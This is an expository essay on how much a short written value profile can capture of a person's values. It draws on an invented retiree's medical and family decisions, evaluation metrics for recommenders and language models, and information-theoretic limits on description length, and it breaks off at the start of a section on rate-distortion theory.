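# How Much of a Person's Values a Short Written Profile Can Capture

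## What a value profile is and who writes and reads one

A value profile describes in ordinary language what a person cares about, so that another person or a program can judge or act as that person would want. Profiles run from one sentence to about a page, so they are bound to leave some things out. Families and doctors consult them when a patient can no longer speak. Designers of film recommenders have tried them in place of numerical customer records, and developers give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, so that answers suit a particular user.

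Joan Petrie, an invented person, is a 68-year-old retired school bookkeeper with a living mother, a brother, a sister, two grown children and a granddaughter. Her full profile reads: "Joan puts her family first. She values honesty. She dislikes waste."

Joan is selling her car, and a buyer writes to ask whether it has ever been in a collision. It has been in a small one. Whoever answers for her can tell from the profile that they should say so, since neither of the other two sentences gives a strong reason not to.

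Then her brother loses his job and asks her to keep it from their mother, who is ninety-one and worries. The profile is little help here, because putting family first could mean keeping the secret to spare her mother or stand by her brother, but it could equally mean not deceiving her mother. Two careful people could read the same three sentences and give her opposite advice.

A year later Joan has a severe stroke, and the hospital needs to know whether to keep her on a ventilator for two weeks although the chance of recovery is poor. Someone going by the profile would probably say no, because intensive care that is unlikely to work looks like waste, and a woman who puts her family first would not want to be a burden. Joan would have said yes. By waste she means food in the bin and lights left on, and she would put up with a great deal for a small chance of seeing her granddaughter grow up.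 This is worse than the profile leaving out the brother, because a reader can't tell from the text that the answer is wrong.

### Values, preferences and records

Joan's profile lists her values, but the hospital needs to know her preference. A value is something a person treats as important across many choices. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, with friends and with strangers. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Schwartz (2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles. Attitudes and norms are narrower because they usually concern one object or situation.

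Schwartz also stresses the order of a person's values, because almost any act serves some values and works against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and conformity at the expense of pleasure and independence. A list of values without their relative importance therefore omits what guides action when they conflict. A trade-off weight is how much of one good a person would give up for another, and the only thing like one in Joan's profile is the word "first".

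A preference is a ranking of particular options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". Joan's willingness to choose two weeks on a ventilator over comfort care alone is a preference in this sense, but her low opinion of ventilators is not. People's preferences also have gaps. Some close once the person thinks the matter over, but others may never close. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the death of two particular acquaintances would be worse than the death of one particular friend. It would be unfair to blame a profile for omitting a ranking that its subject does not have.

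The term "value profile" has two meanings. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a natural-language description of the values that bear on a given task, which is the sense that matters for Joan. Other researchers use it for a row of numerical scores, which somebody then has to put into words. The writer of a profile usually works from a source record, which is fuller evidence such as an interview transcript or a list of past ratings. The reader is the person or model that uses the profile to make predictions or decisions. Joan's readers might include her sister, a hospital doctor and the software that drafts her letters.

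### Who writes the profile

Some people write their own profiles. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had participants write a short paragraph about what they wanted from a task, then gave it to a language model as a guide. The paragraph is then both the record of the person's preferences and the profile the model reads, so anything the person did not think to mention is missing.

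Other profiles come from behaviour. Sorensen and colleagues give one language model a person's past ratings, such as whether a message is toxic or an act immoral, and it writes a profile that would explain them. A second model reads the profile and predicts how the same person rated other items. The person need not say anything about their values and may never see the profile. Sorensen and colleagues call such profiles guesses about the values behind the ratings. That description is accurate, because several values can lead to the same answer. Schwartz gives the example of someone who picks free speech as the most important goal for society. Most people who choose it presumably value openness and tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government could make the same choice.

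A third way to produce a profile is with a questionnaire. Each item in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person in a sentence or two, say someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, without naming the value involved. Respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use a version with 57 portraits, each tied to one of 19 values. They average a respondent's ratings for each value, compare the averages with the respondent's overall level, and sort the results into five bands. A normalized score above 1 is labeled "Strongly prioritize", a score between −0.5 and 0.5 is "Near average", and the lowest band is "Much lower priority". They compare scores with the respondent's overall level because some people call nearly everything important.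 As a result, a value in a low band may still matter a good deal to the person and merely rank below the others.

Some projects ask a language model to write a fuller profile than bands provide. *ExpertIVS* (2026) divides one person's answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, among fourteen prompted copies of a model. One copy summarizes the demographic facts, each of the others covers one area of values, and the fourteen passages together make the profile. The prompt in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) instructs the model not to summarize individual answers. It requests stable patterns under seven headings, in at most 1,500 words, from which another model could predict replies on any topic. The model writing the profile therefore has to generalize beyond the recorded answers.

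### Four settings

Recommender systems, which choose films, products or articles for a customer, normally represent that customer as a long string of unreadable numbers. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed replacing the numbers with a short text. One step writes the text from ratings, reviews or viewing history, and a second recommends items from that text alone. The customer can then read the text and correct it. It has to stay short because a longer text, though it captures more about the person, takes more effort to check. Dai, Zhou and Joachims (2024), in *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation*, built a version with two language models, one to write the profile and one to predict from it. These profiles mostly describe taste, such as a liking for prison dramas, which is narrower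 than values. But the method is much the same, and the records are far larger than any available for moral or medical choices.

An advance directive states what medical care a person would want after losing the capacity to decide. Pope (2025), in *Advance Directives*, describes two basic kinds in American law: the living will, which records instructions or preferences about treatment, and the health care power of attorney, which names someone to decide. Anyone who decides for such a patient, whether by appointment or as next of kin, is called a surrogate. A living will might refuse life support in permanent unconsciousness, or ask for life to be prolonged whatever the odds and the cost. Pope adds that a statement of core values and priorities can help as much as a list of treatments, or more, because most treatment decisions cannot be foreseen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007),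 in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, likewise hold that no directive, however detailed, gives clear instructions for every clinical situation. In England, according to the NHS's *Advance statement about your care wishes*, a refusal of specific treatments binds doctors if it meets certain criteria. A statement of wishes, beliefs and values, which is the closer of the two to a value profile, does not bind them, though they must take it into account.

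Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions or having them rate or choose between options. A common method offers two options at a time and assumes that each has a hidden score, its utility, for the person choosing. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the person picks A over B is $1/(1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)})$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two utilities. Equal utilities give A a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. If each utility is a weighted sum of the option's features, researchers can estimate the weights from enough choices. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) learns such weights from survey answers, to help align transplant policy with people's values. But weights can't quite express a strict rule. Joan, for example, might refuse any care home more than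 an hour from her granddaughter, whatever the price. *GUIDE* (2026) therefore mixes forced choices with questions about such rules, direct comparisons of how much two considerations matter, and free-text statements, and at each turn selects the question with the highest expected information. The result of elicitation is often a set of numbers, but it can also be text. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) shows people what a model has inferred from their choices as plain statements that they can edit.

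In the newest setting, a language model receives a description of a person in its prompt, the text it is given before it answers. Sometimes the aim is to predict what the person would say, as with survey replies, and sometimes it is to serve the person, which can require a different answer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh want advice that reflects a user's priorities, and they state that they are not trying to predict the user's choices. Their method first identifies the values relevant to a question. The prompt then names only the two of those that matter most to the user, with up to two that matter less to the user than average, and asks for a recommendation that prioritizes the first two. For comparison, they use one prompt that lists all 19 values by band, with definitions, and another that gives only age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity.

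A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, based on all the text so far, including the description. If "Joan dislikes waste" appears a few lines above the question, some continuations become more likely and others less likely. The description doesn't change the model's stored parameters, so it stops having an effect once it is removed from the prompt. Sorensen and colleagues give an example in which a model they had trained further for the purpose is asked whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, immoral or dependent on context. The model puts nearly all its probability on "moral" after a profile that stresses individual liberty, and on "immoral" after one that ranks the collective good above individual needs.

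Nothing in this process shows when a question falls outside what the profile covers. If the profile doesn't mention ventilators, the model still answers, based on whatever its training text suggests about people who sound like Joan. A human stranger would do something similar, but might stop to ask.

### Three places where information goes missing

Between a person and a decision made on that person's behalf, information can drop out at three points.

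Information about a person's values can be lost before it is recorded, partly because, as Li and colleagues note, people have imperfect insight into their own wishes, find them hard to put into words, and do not foresee unusual cases. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, observes that values seldom enter awareness in everyday decisions and tend to surface when they conflict, so asking people to fill in a form when they face no such conflict may not work well. Behaviour is also incomplete evidence. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that options differ in many ways at once, and a choice does not show which difference drove it. Radlinski and colleagues give the example of a made-up film viewer who dislikes *The Hangover*. The generated summary says that the viewer does not like romantic comedies, but the viewer explains that the problem is drunken behaviour and that more refined romantic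 comedies are welcome. The thumbs-down never contained that reason, so the information was already missing when the summary was generated, and the summary confidently stated a wrong preference instead.

A profile can also leave out information that is in the record. Dai and colleagues had a model compress thirty film ratings into as few as fifty words. A profile that short has to omit some details, most likely the ones that come up rarely. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024), which builds its profiles from reviews, warns that preferences which reviewers seldom mention will not appear in them. Some values may be impossible to state in general terms, whoever writes the profile.

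The last place an error can enter is between the text and the reader's decision. Li and colleagues imagine a user who reports enjoying articles about tennis. That could mean articles about the professional circuit or advice on improving one's own serve, and a reader can pick the wrong meaning even though the sentence is true. A reader may also not have the text at all. Pope notes that a living will may not be available when and where it is needed.

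Radlinski and colleagues remark that a recommender that works from a summary can only be as good as the summary. This is nearly true of any reader who knows nothing else about the person, since that reader could do better only by a lucky guess. It is less true of a surrogate such as Joan's sister, who has known her for sixty years and may use the three sentences as a reminder or overrule them.

The ventilator mistake could have arisen at any of the three places, and the fix depends on which. Perhaps nobody ever asked Joan about serious illness. A longer profile would not help then, because the answer is not in the record; someone needed to ask her about ventilators. Or perhaps she explained herself fully in an hour's interview, and the writer reduced it to "dislikes waste". The record then already contains the answer, so the sensible fix is to write a better summary or hand over the transcript,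 not to interview her again. Or the profile may have said that Joan hates throwing away food and usable things, and the reader wrongly applied this to intensive care. In that case the record and profile are both sound, and the fix is a different reader, more training, or an instruction to say when the profile does not cover the question.

All three lead to the same visible result, a wrong answer at the bedside. To tell them apart, the same reader has to make the same decisions twice, once with the profile and once with the full record, and someone has to check both sets of answers against what Joan herself would choose.

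## How to measure how much a profile captures

After her stroke, Joan can't say whether others chose as she would have, so researchers test profiles on people who can still answer. They collect a person's answers to many questions, set some aside, and write a profile from the rest. Then they measure how well a reader who has only the profile predicts the answers they set aside.

### Running the test

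Suppose several hundred people each answer sixty questions about what they would do or want. For each person, a researcher randomly picks forty answers to serve as the source record and withholds the other twenty. A writer turns the forty into a profile without seeing the withheld answers. A reader then predicts the withheld answers, first with no information about the person, then with the profile, and then with all forty answers. A few weeks later, each person answers their twenty withheld questions again, and the rate at which they give the same answers is the retest ceiling.

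Only the information about the person should differ between conditions. The reader and the instructions have to stay the same, and the record has to consist of exactly the answers the profile was based on. Keeping the reader the same is easy with a language model, which starts afresh each time. A human reader can't forget the forty answers after seeing them, so the answers have to come last or go to a different reader. Researchers who train a model for the task also have to keep it from learning the habits of the people in the test. Sorensen and colleagues do this by training on half the people and testing on the other half.

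Say the reader gets 60% of the locked-away answers right with no information, 68% with the profile and 70% with the full record, and people repeat 80% of their own answers. These numbers are invented. The profile is worth 8 points, which looks large or small depending on the comparison:

$$\text{share of the record retained}=\frac{68-60}{70-60}=80\%$$

$$\text{share of the reachable gap closed}=\frac{68-60}{80-60}=40\%$$

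Summarizing lowered the score by only 2 points. The full record scored another 10 points below people's own consistency, and rewriting the profile won't recover those points unless the reader failed to use information in the record. The money would be better spent on asking more questions or finding a better reader.

Either share can mislead when someone quotes it alone, as two more invented cases show.

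| Invented case | No information | Profile | Full record | Retest | Record retained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 68% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| A thin record | 60% | 61.6% | 62% | 80% | 80% | 8% |
| A rich record, badly summarized | 60% | 68% | 76% | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The thin record might be forty answers about holidays, which hardly help with anything else. The profile written from it also keeps 80% of the possible gain, but that gain is close to zero. The profile written from the rich record closes 40% of the gap, as in the original example, but it loses half of what the reader could have gained, so a better summary would be well worth writing.

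A bare "68% correct" is worse than either share because it omits the 60% that an uninformed reader would get. Some researchers instead divide by the retest ceiling, which gives 68/80, or 85%. That looks high, but the uninformed reader scores 75% on the same scale. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had committed in advance to this ratio, which they call normalized accuracy. Their main text reports the raw accuracy beside the retest figure, which is clearer.

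Chance could also explain some of the 2-point gap between the profile and the record, because each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points with only 1,000 locked-away answers. Comparing the conditions question by question removes some of the noise. But when the record beats the baseline by only a point or so, the share retained is close to meaningless.

### What the reader would know anyway

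The choice of baseline affects these calculations more than it seems to. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. They scored each prediction as 1 minus its error, measured as a fraction of the scale's range, so missing by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. When given all of a person's answers, the model averaged 0.748.

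With a person's full record, the model scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with fourteen demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance, and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The full record's gain is therefore 0.119 over random answers, 0.014 over the model with no information, and 0.002 over the model with demographic facts. Peng and colleagues recall that an earlier test of these simulated people reported 88% of retest accuracy, without a demographic comparison.

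Random guessing is nearly always too easy a baseline. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, Park and colleagues calculate that random guessing gets 35% right, while giving everyone the sample's most common answer gets 59.3%. The sensible baseline is a guess based on what the reader would know without the profile. Hospital staff know Joan's age and sex before they read three sentences about her, so a profile that only helps them guess that she is an older woman adds no information.

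A baseline with no language model is also worth trying, because a model's score can look impressive until a simpler method matches it. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires as particular Lithuanian employees, and scored how closely the answers as a group matched the statistical structure of the real ones. The best model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the employees the models played scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a standard formula for how answers vary together, scored 0.82 when fitted to other employees' answers.

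Researchers who simulate whole experiments face a similar problem. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines the common check of whether the simulated effect falls within a set margin of the human effect. A simulation that always predicts no effect passes this check whenever the 90% interval around the human estimate lies inside the margin.

### How consistent people are

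People don't always repeat their own answers, and how often they do depends on the question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Three were easy. In one, the two patients would gain the same number of years of life, but one had waited seven years and the other, who was severely obese, had waited one. Participants made their usual choice about 99% of the time. In the three choices that divided participants, they made their usual choice only 86 to 88% of the time.

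Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature of a patient, and found that answers were least consistent when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. Joan's brother's secret is probably a similarly close call. If she would answer one way on Monday and the other on Thursday, no profile can predict her answer correctly on both days.

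The retest ceiling is a reasonable guide to what a good reader can achieve, but it isn't a mathematical limit. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will give matching answers on two random occasions only $0.86^2+0.14^2\approx76\%$ of the time. A reader who always predicts that person's usual choice would be right 86% of the time, which is above the retest figure.

A longer delay between the two tests will also usually lower the ceiling, so the same 68% will close a larger share of a smaller gap. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their answers after two weeks. On 108 of 131 questions, they were more consistent than an earlier reliability estimate based on surveys two years apart. We learn rather little from a two-week retest about a document that Joan's doctors may open ten years from now.

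### Usable information

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, doesn't measure how sure the reader was. A reader might put the chance that Joan tells the buyer about the collision at 60% without her profile and at 95% with it. In both cases the reader predicts that she tells him, so accuracy doesn't change.

Log loss does change. For each question, take the probability that the reader gave to the person's actual answer, and compute minus its logarithm to base 2. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a quarter costs 2 bits, 60% costs 0.74 and 95% costs 0.07. Usable information is the drop in average log loss when the reader gets the text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced it as predictive V-information, where V is the set of prediction methods open to the reader. Sorensen and colleagues added the question,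 which the reader sees with or without a profile:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\text{profile}\to\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=H_{\mathcal V}(\text{answer}\mid\varnothing,\text{question})-H_{\mathcal V}(\text{answer}\mid\text{profile},\text{question})$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average log loss that any method in V can reach, and $\varnothing$ is a blank where the profile would go. Nobody can try every method. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, therefore train one model twice, once with the text and once with the blank, and compare the two on cases kept out of training. Sorensen and colleagues do the same for profiles. Writing $L$ for the average loss on held-out answers, the estimates are

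$$\text{usable information}=L_{\varnothing}-L_{\text{profile}}$$

$$\text{information preserved}=\frac{L_{\varnothing}-L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\varnothing}-L_{\text{record}}}$$

Suppose the average loss per answer is 1.00 bit with no information about the person, 0.86 with the profile and 0.80 with the full record. The profile then provides 0.14 bits of usable information per answer and the record provides 0.20, so the profile preserves 70% of the record's usable information. Sorensen and colleagues use this ratio when they report that their profiles preserve over 70% on four large sets of ratings.

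This measure is the log-loss counterpart of the share of the record retained, and it has the same weakness, because information that never reached the record doesn't count against the profile. It can also make a small amount sound large. An average loss of 0.86 bits is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 55% every time, and 0.80 bits is equivalent to about 57%. Guessing by coin toss on yes-or-no questions gives a loss of 1 bit, so this reader has learned only a little about anyone from either text.

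Usable information has the clearest advantage over accuracy when one answer dominates. If 90% of people say yes, a reader with a useless profile can be 90% accurate by always guessing yes. If 55% say yes, the same strategy is 55% accurate. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that usable information is zero in both cases, because the loss without the text already reflects how common each answer is. A researcher can also measure what Joan's profile adds to her age and sex by giving the reader her age and sex both with and without the profile. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this as usable conditional information.

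### Why the reader matters

Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepting an opponent's coded messages. In classical information theory, the coded messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the decoded ones, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them, but to everyone else they are noise. The usable information in ordinary text also depends on the reader, though less dramatically. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BART-base extracted the most usable information from the same sentences, and GPT2-small extracted the least.

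The amount of usable information in a profile also depends on what the reader already knows. Joan's sister could have written the three sentences herself, so they may contain no usable information for her, but they would contain some for a doctor who has never met Joan. A figure such as 0.14 bits therefore applies only to a particular combination of text, reader and set of questions.

A profile can score higher than the record it came from. A summary can't contain more information about Joan's answers than the record and the writer's general knowledge together, but it can be easier to use. Xu and colleagues make this point about decoding, and *Data Checklist* (2024) makes it about processed data in general. A model that handles a two-hour transcript poorly might do better with a one-page profile. The ratio would then exceed 100%, most likely because the model is a weak reader. An exceptionally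 skilled profile writer would be a much less likely explanation.

Usable information can be negative for a single answer, but in theory its average can't be, because the theory assumes that the reader can ignore an unhelpful text. Suppose the doctor puts the chance that Joan wants the ventilator at 50% before reading "She dislikes waste" and at 20% afterward. If Joan does want it, the loss rises from 1 bit to 2.32 bits, so the profile provided minus 1.32 bits of usable information on this question. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes these as cases where the model does better by ignoring the input. Real readers don't reliably ignore unhelpful text, so even the average can be negative for a model not trained for the task.

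### Easy questions and leaked answers

Most people value honesty, so a reader who has never heard of Joan will guess that she does. Psychologists who study first impressions have long known that someone can seem to judge a stranger's personality accurately just by describing a typical person, because most people resemble the average (*Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*). *Who Did I Swipe On?* corrects for this by subtracting the average answer to each question. If people rate honesty 5.5 out of 6 on average and Joan gives it a 6, then "She values honesty" is true of her but barely distinguishes her from other people. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compares people with others of their own sex and broad age group, which also removes part of what demographics would predict.

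Easy questions raise every raw figure. Doubling the number of questions in the invented test by adding ones that everybody always answers the same way changes 60, 68, 70 and 80% to 80, 84, 85 and 90%. The profile's raw score rises from 68% to 84%, but the two shares stay at 80% and 40%, which is a good reason to prefer them.

Leaks are harder to correct for. A held-out question may reword one the person has already answered, so the reader only has to look up the answer. Park and colleagues compared every survey question in their test with every question in their interview, a total of 54,694 pairs, and dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions as near duplicates. Keeping them would have raised the accuracy of predictions from the interviews by 2.9 points. Even after this screening, a language model that read 200 of the transcripts judged that they stated the answer to 10.5% of the remaining questions,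 and stated or implied the answer to 41.4%.

If Joan told an interviewer that she wants the ventilator, a good reader should find that answer. But a score built on questions she already answered measures how well the reader looks things up, and it won't carry over to situations she never discussed. Leaked answers may also make a profile look worse than it is. A transcript keeps the exact answer but a profile often drops it, so leaks raise the transcript's score more than the profile's.

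The model's training data may also have included the question, so its answer may not come from the profile. In Peng and colleagues' studies, simulated people stuck with a preselected option, as real people tend to, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The most likely explanation is that the training data described the classic experiment.

### What an average conceals

A representative might make 100 decisions for Joan in a year, 99 about letters, shopping and appointments, and one about a ventilator. If the representative gets 95 of the small decisions right and the ventilator decision wrong, their accuracy is 95%, but Joan would think the result a disaster.

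Researchers can weight decisions by what is at stake, though someone has to choose the weights. Counting every decision equally is also a choice of weights, and a strange one for this purpose. Researchers should at least report results for medical, financial and everyday decisions separately. High-stakes decisions are rare and supply few test cases, so the figure that matters most will also be the least certain. Boerstler and colleagues' results add another difficulty, because people were least consistent in close calls, and in that study even the close calls were high-stakes decisions about who gets a kidney.

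Correlation raises a different problem because it can rise a lot when accuracy barely changes. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. Given their full records, it predicts 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, so accuracy hasn't changed, but the model now ranks the two people correctly. For one real question of this sort, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. That improvement is very useful to a researcher who wants to know which people feel least in control, but of little use to someone who has to act for one of those people.

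A correlation can also be calculated either across people or within one person. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* distinguishes trait accuracy, which compares different people on one trait, from profile accuracy, which compares different traits within one person. Peng and colleagues calculate their correlations across people and get an average of 0.197. They note that an earlier interview study, which reported much higher correlations, had calculated them across each person's answers. The comparison within one person is the useful one for Joan's brother, since what matters is whether Joan cares more about candour than about sparing her mother. But resemblance to the average person inflates this kind of correlation, so the average needs to be subtracted first.

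### Predicting answers and respecting values

A reader could predict all of Joan's answers and still serve her badly, because her answers reflect slips, moods and habits she regrets. Suppose she tends to underrate compound interest and asks for help choosing between two savings accounts. The best predictor would pick the account she would wrongly have picked herself, but she wanted the better one. Peng and colleagues found that their simulated people answered factual questions more accurately than the real people did. They rightly counted this as a failure because they were trying to imitate people, but it might well be a merit in an assistant.

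A profile can predict a person's answers well and still be wrong about their reasons. "Joan hates spending money" and "Joan dislikes waste" could predict the same answers to twenty questions about groceries, even though one of them is unfair to her. They would predict different answers about whether to pay for her granddaughter's education. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles and decide which of the values they endorse, although it is debatable whether a person's approval is a good test.

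Part of this problem comes from the answers used to score the profile, which researchers can change without changing the formulas. Instead of Joan's first reply, they could use the one she gives after hearing what a ventilator involves, talking to her children and sleeping on it. Such answers are much harder to collect than survey clicks, so there will be fewer of them and the margins of error will grow. For choices like the ventilator, a rough estimate of how well the profile matches her considered answers would still be more useful than a precise estimate of how well it matches her first reactions.

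## Why some values fit in a few sentences and others do not

Joan's profile is at most a page long, but her answers to every question that might come up would fill a library. How much a page can hold depends on how much information English carries. Shannon (1951) estimated this in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* using a guessing game. He asked people to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and told them the right letter whenever they missed. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the guesser got 89 right. A letter that a reader can guess carries little information, so Shannon could convert the scores into bits. For a guesser who had already seen 100 letters, he estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, or very roughly one.

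A hundred words take up about 600 characters, including spaces, so they carry roughly 600 bits, or 360 to 780 across Shannon's range. Language models are trained on a similar task, predicting the next piece of text, and their results agree with his. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an estimate consistent with one bit per character. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that estimates from four models were within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters and kept decreasing slowly up to about 10,000. Long documents therefore carry less information per character than short ones, but one bit per character is close enough for a page.

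The 600 bits are an upper limit on how much a reader can learn about Joan from the profile, because some of them encode style. For example, "Joan dislikes waste" and "Joan can't bear waste" are worded differently but give a reader almost the same information about her.

### Counting what has to be described

Six hundred bits is plenty for some descriptions. Twenty values can come in $20!$ different orders, and picking out one of them takes

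$$\log_2(20!)\approx 61\text{ bits,}$$

which is about ten words' worth. The five bands into which Poole and Jahanbakhsh sort 19 values hold even less, at most 44 bits.

Now suppose Joan is moving to a smaller flat and cares about ten things that a flat either has or lacks, such as a garden, a lift, a spare room and a bath. That makes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ kinds of flat. If her ranking of them followed no pattern at all, recording it would take

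$$\log_2(1024!)\approx 8{,}770\text{ bits,}$$

or nearly 1,500 words of English with no bit spent on style. With twenty features instead of ten, it would take more than three million words.

But suppose each feature adds a fixed amount to how much Joan likes a flat, whatever else the flat has. Ten weights determine the whole ranking. If each weight has 32 possible levels, from strongly against to strongly for, it takes 5 bits to record, and all ten take 50. Twenty features would take 100. The length of the description depends far more on how Joan's likes and dislikes combine than on how many she has.

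### When features add up

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, two decision theorists, worked out in 1976 when a person's preferences come apart into pieces like this. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, summarize the conditions. A group of features is preferentially independent of the rest if the person ranks the options within the group the same way whatever the rest are like. In symbols, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ as two settings of the group and $y_1$ and $y_2$ as two settings of everything else,

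$$x_1y_1\succeq x_2y_1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad x_1y_2\succeq x_2y_2,$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". If Joan prefers a flat with a garden to the same flat without one, and this holds with or without a lift, a bath and the rest, then her liking for gardens is preferentially independent of the other features.

People often state preferences that hold only when other things are equal. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant that a round table was better if the two were much alike in height, wood, price and so on, not that any round table was better than any square one.

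All-else-equal statements take only one bit per feature, but they don't show how a person would trade one feature against another. If Joan likes gardens and lifts, we can tell that she would prefer a flat with both to a flat with neither, but not whether she would choose a flat with only a garden over one with only a lift. With ten features, ten such statements settle the choice between two flats only when one flat is at least as good in every respect, which is true of 11% of the possible pairs.

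Additive independence is the stronger condition that supplies it. It requires that each feature contribute its own amount to a total,

$$v(\text{flat})=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{10}x_{10},$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the flat has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the trade-off weight. If a lift is worth 20 to Joan, a garden 12 and a bath 5, she will give up the garden and the bath together to get the lift.

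"She values honesty" and "She dislikes waste" describe what she prefers when all else is equal. A reader can use them to predict how she would handle the sale of the car, but not what she would do about her brother's secret, where honesty conflicts with something else she values.

### Conditions, thresholds and strict priorities

Joan wants to live on the top floor if the building has a lift and on the ground floor if it doesn't. No single weight for "top floor" can express this, because the weight would have to be positive in some buildings and negative in others. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Their conditional preference networks (CP-nets) record, for each feature, which other features affect the person's preference about it and what the person prefers in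 each case. For the diner, these three preferences are enough to rank all four combinations of soup and wine.

Conditional preferences can be described briefly when each depends on only a few other things. Suppose a flat has ten yes-or-no features, and the preference about each depends on two others. Naming those two takes about 5.2 bits and stating a preference for each of their four combinations takes 4 more, so all ten features take about 92 bits. If each preference depended on all nine other features, it would have to cover 512 combinations, and the ten features would take 5,120 bits.

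A writer can sometimes remove a condition by finding a better word. Joan dislikes climbing stairs, not floors as such. Once "few stairs to climb" replaces "top floor" in the list of features, the exception is unnecessary and a single weight is enough. The same method works for the diner, who wants wine that suits the soup. This is the strongest reason to describe values in a profile as well as preferences, since one well-chosen value can replace many exceptions. But a badly chosen one, like "waste" in Joan's profile, causes mistakes in just as many cases.

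Plain weights also fail to capture thresholds. Joan will lend her brother money freely until she would have to touch what she has saved for the roof, and then she will lend nothing. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, describes a farmer named Gerry who has promised to help a neighbour with the harvest, but who would break his word to protect the life or limb of someone close to him. A one-in-a-million risk to that person is obviously too small to justify breaking the promise, and a one-in-two risk is enough. Hooker asks where the threshold lies and does not claim to know. It would be hard to include in a profile because Gerry has probably never worked it out, not because it would take many words. There are about 19 doublings between those two risks, so giving the threshold to within a factor of two takes little more than 4 bits, or a phrase like "one in a thousand".

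Some people also have absolute priorities, where the smallest amount of one thing outranks any amount of another. Hooker gives the general form: never do A, never do B unless necessary to avoid A, never do C unless necessary to avoid A or B, and so on. Alphabetical order works the same way, because the second letter matters only when the first letters are equal. Ranking ten features this way takes 22 bits, plus one bit per feature to record whether Joan wants it.

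| What the description covers | Bits | English words at 6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Which of ten features Joan likes, without trade-offs | 10 | 2 |
| The same, in strict order of priority | 32 | 5 |
| Ten weights | 50 | 8 |
| Ten features, each depending on two others | about 92 | 15 |
| Any ranking of the 1,024 flats | 8,770 | 1,460 |

Real sentences need several times as many words as the last column allows, but the proportions are informative. Strict priorities settle every choice and take fewer words to state than weights, which may be why they are so common in mottoes. But they are seldom true. If "Joan puts her family first" stated an absolute priority, Joan would throw away a week's food to save her brother a minute's walk. A sensible reader takes "first" to mean a large weight and has to guess how large.

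### How much error to tolerate

Joan's daughter, who is viewing flats for her, can manage without Joan's complete ranking as long as she gets most choices right and the important ones nearly always right. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, deals with this kind of trade-off between length and accuracy. It defines the shortest description from which a reader can reconstruct something to within a tolerated average error.

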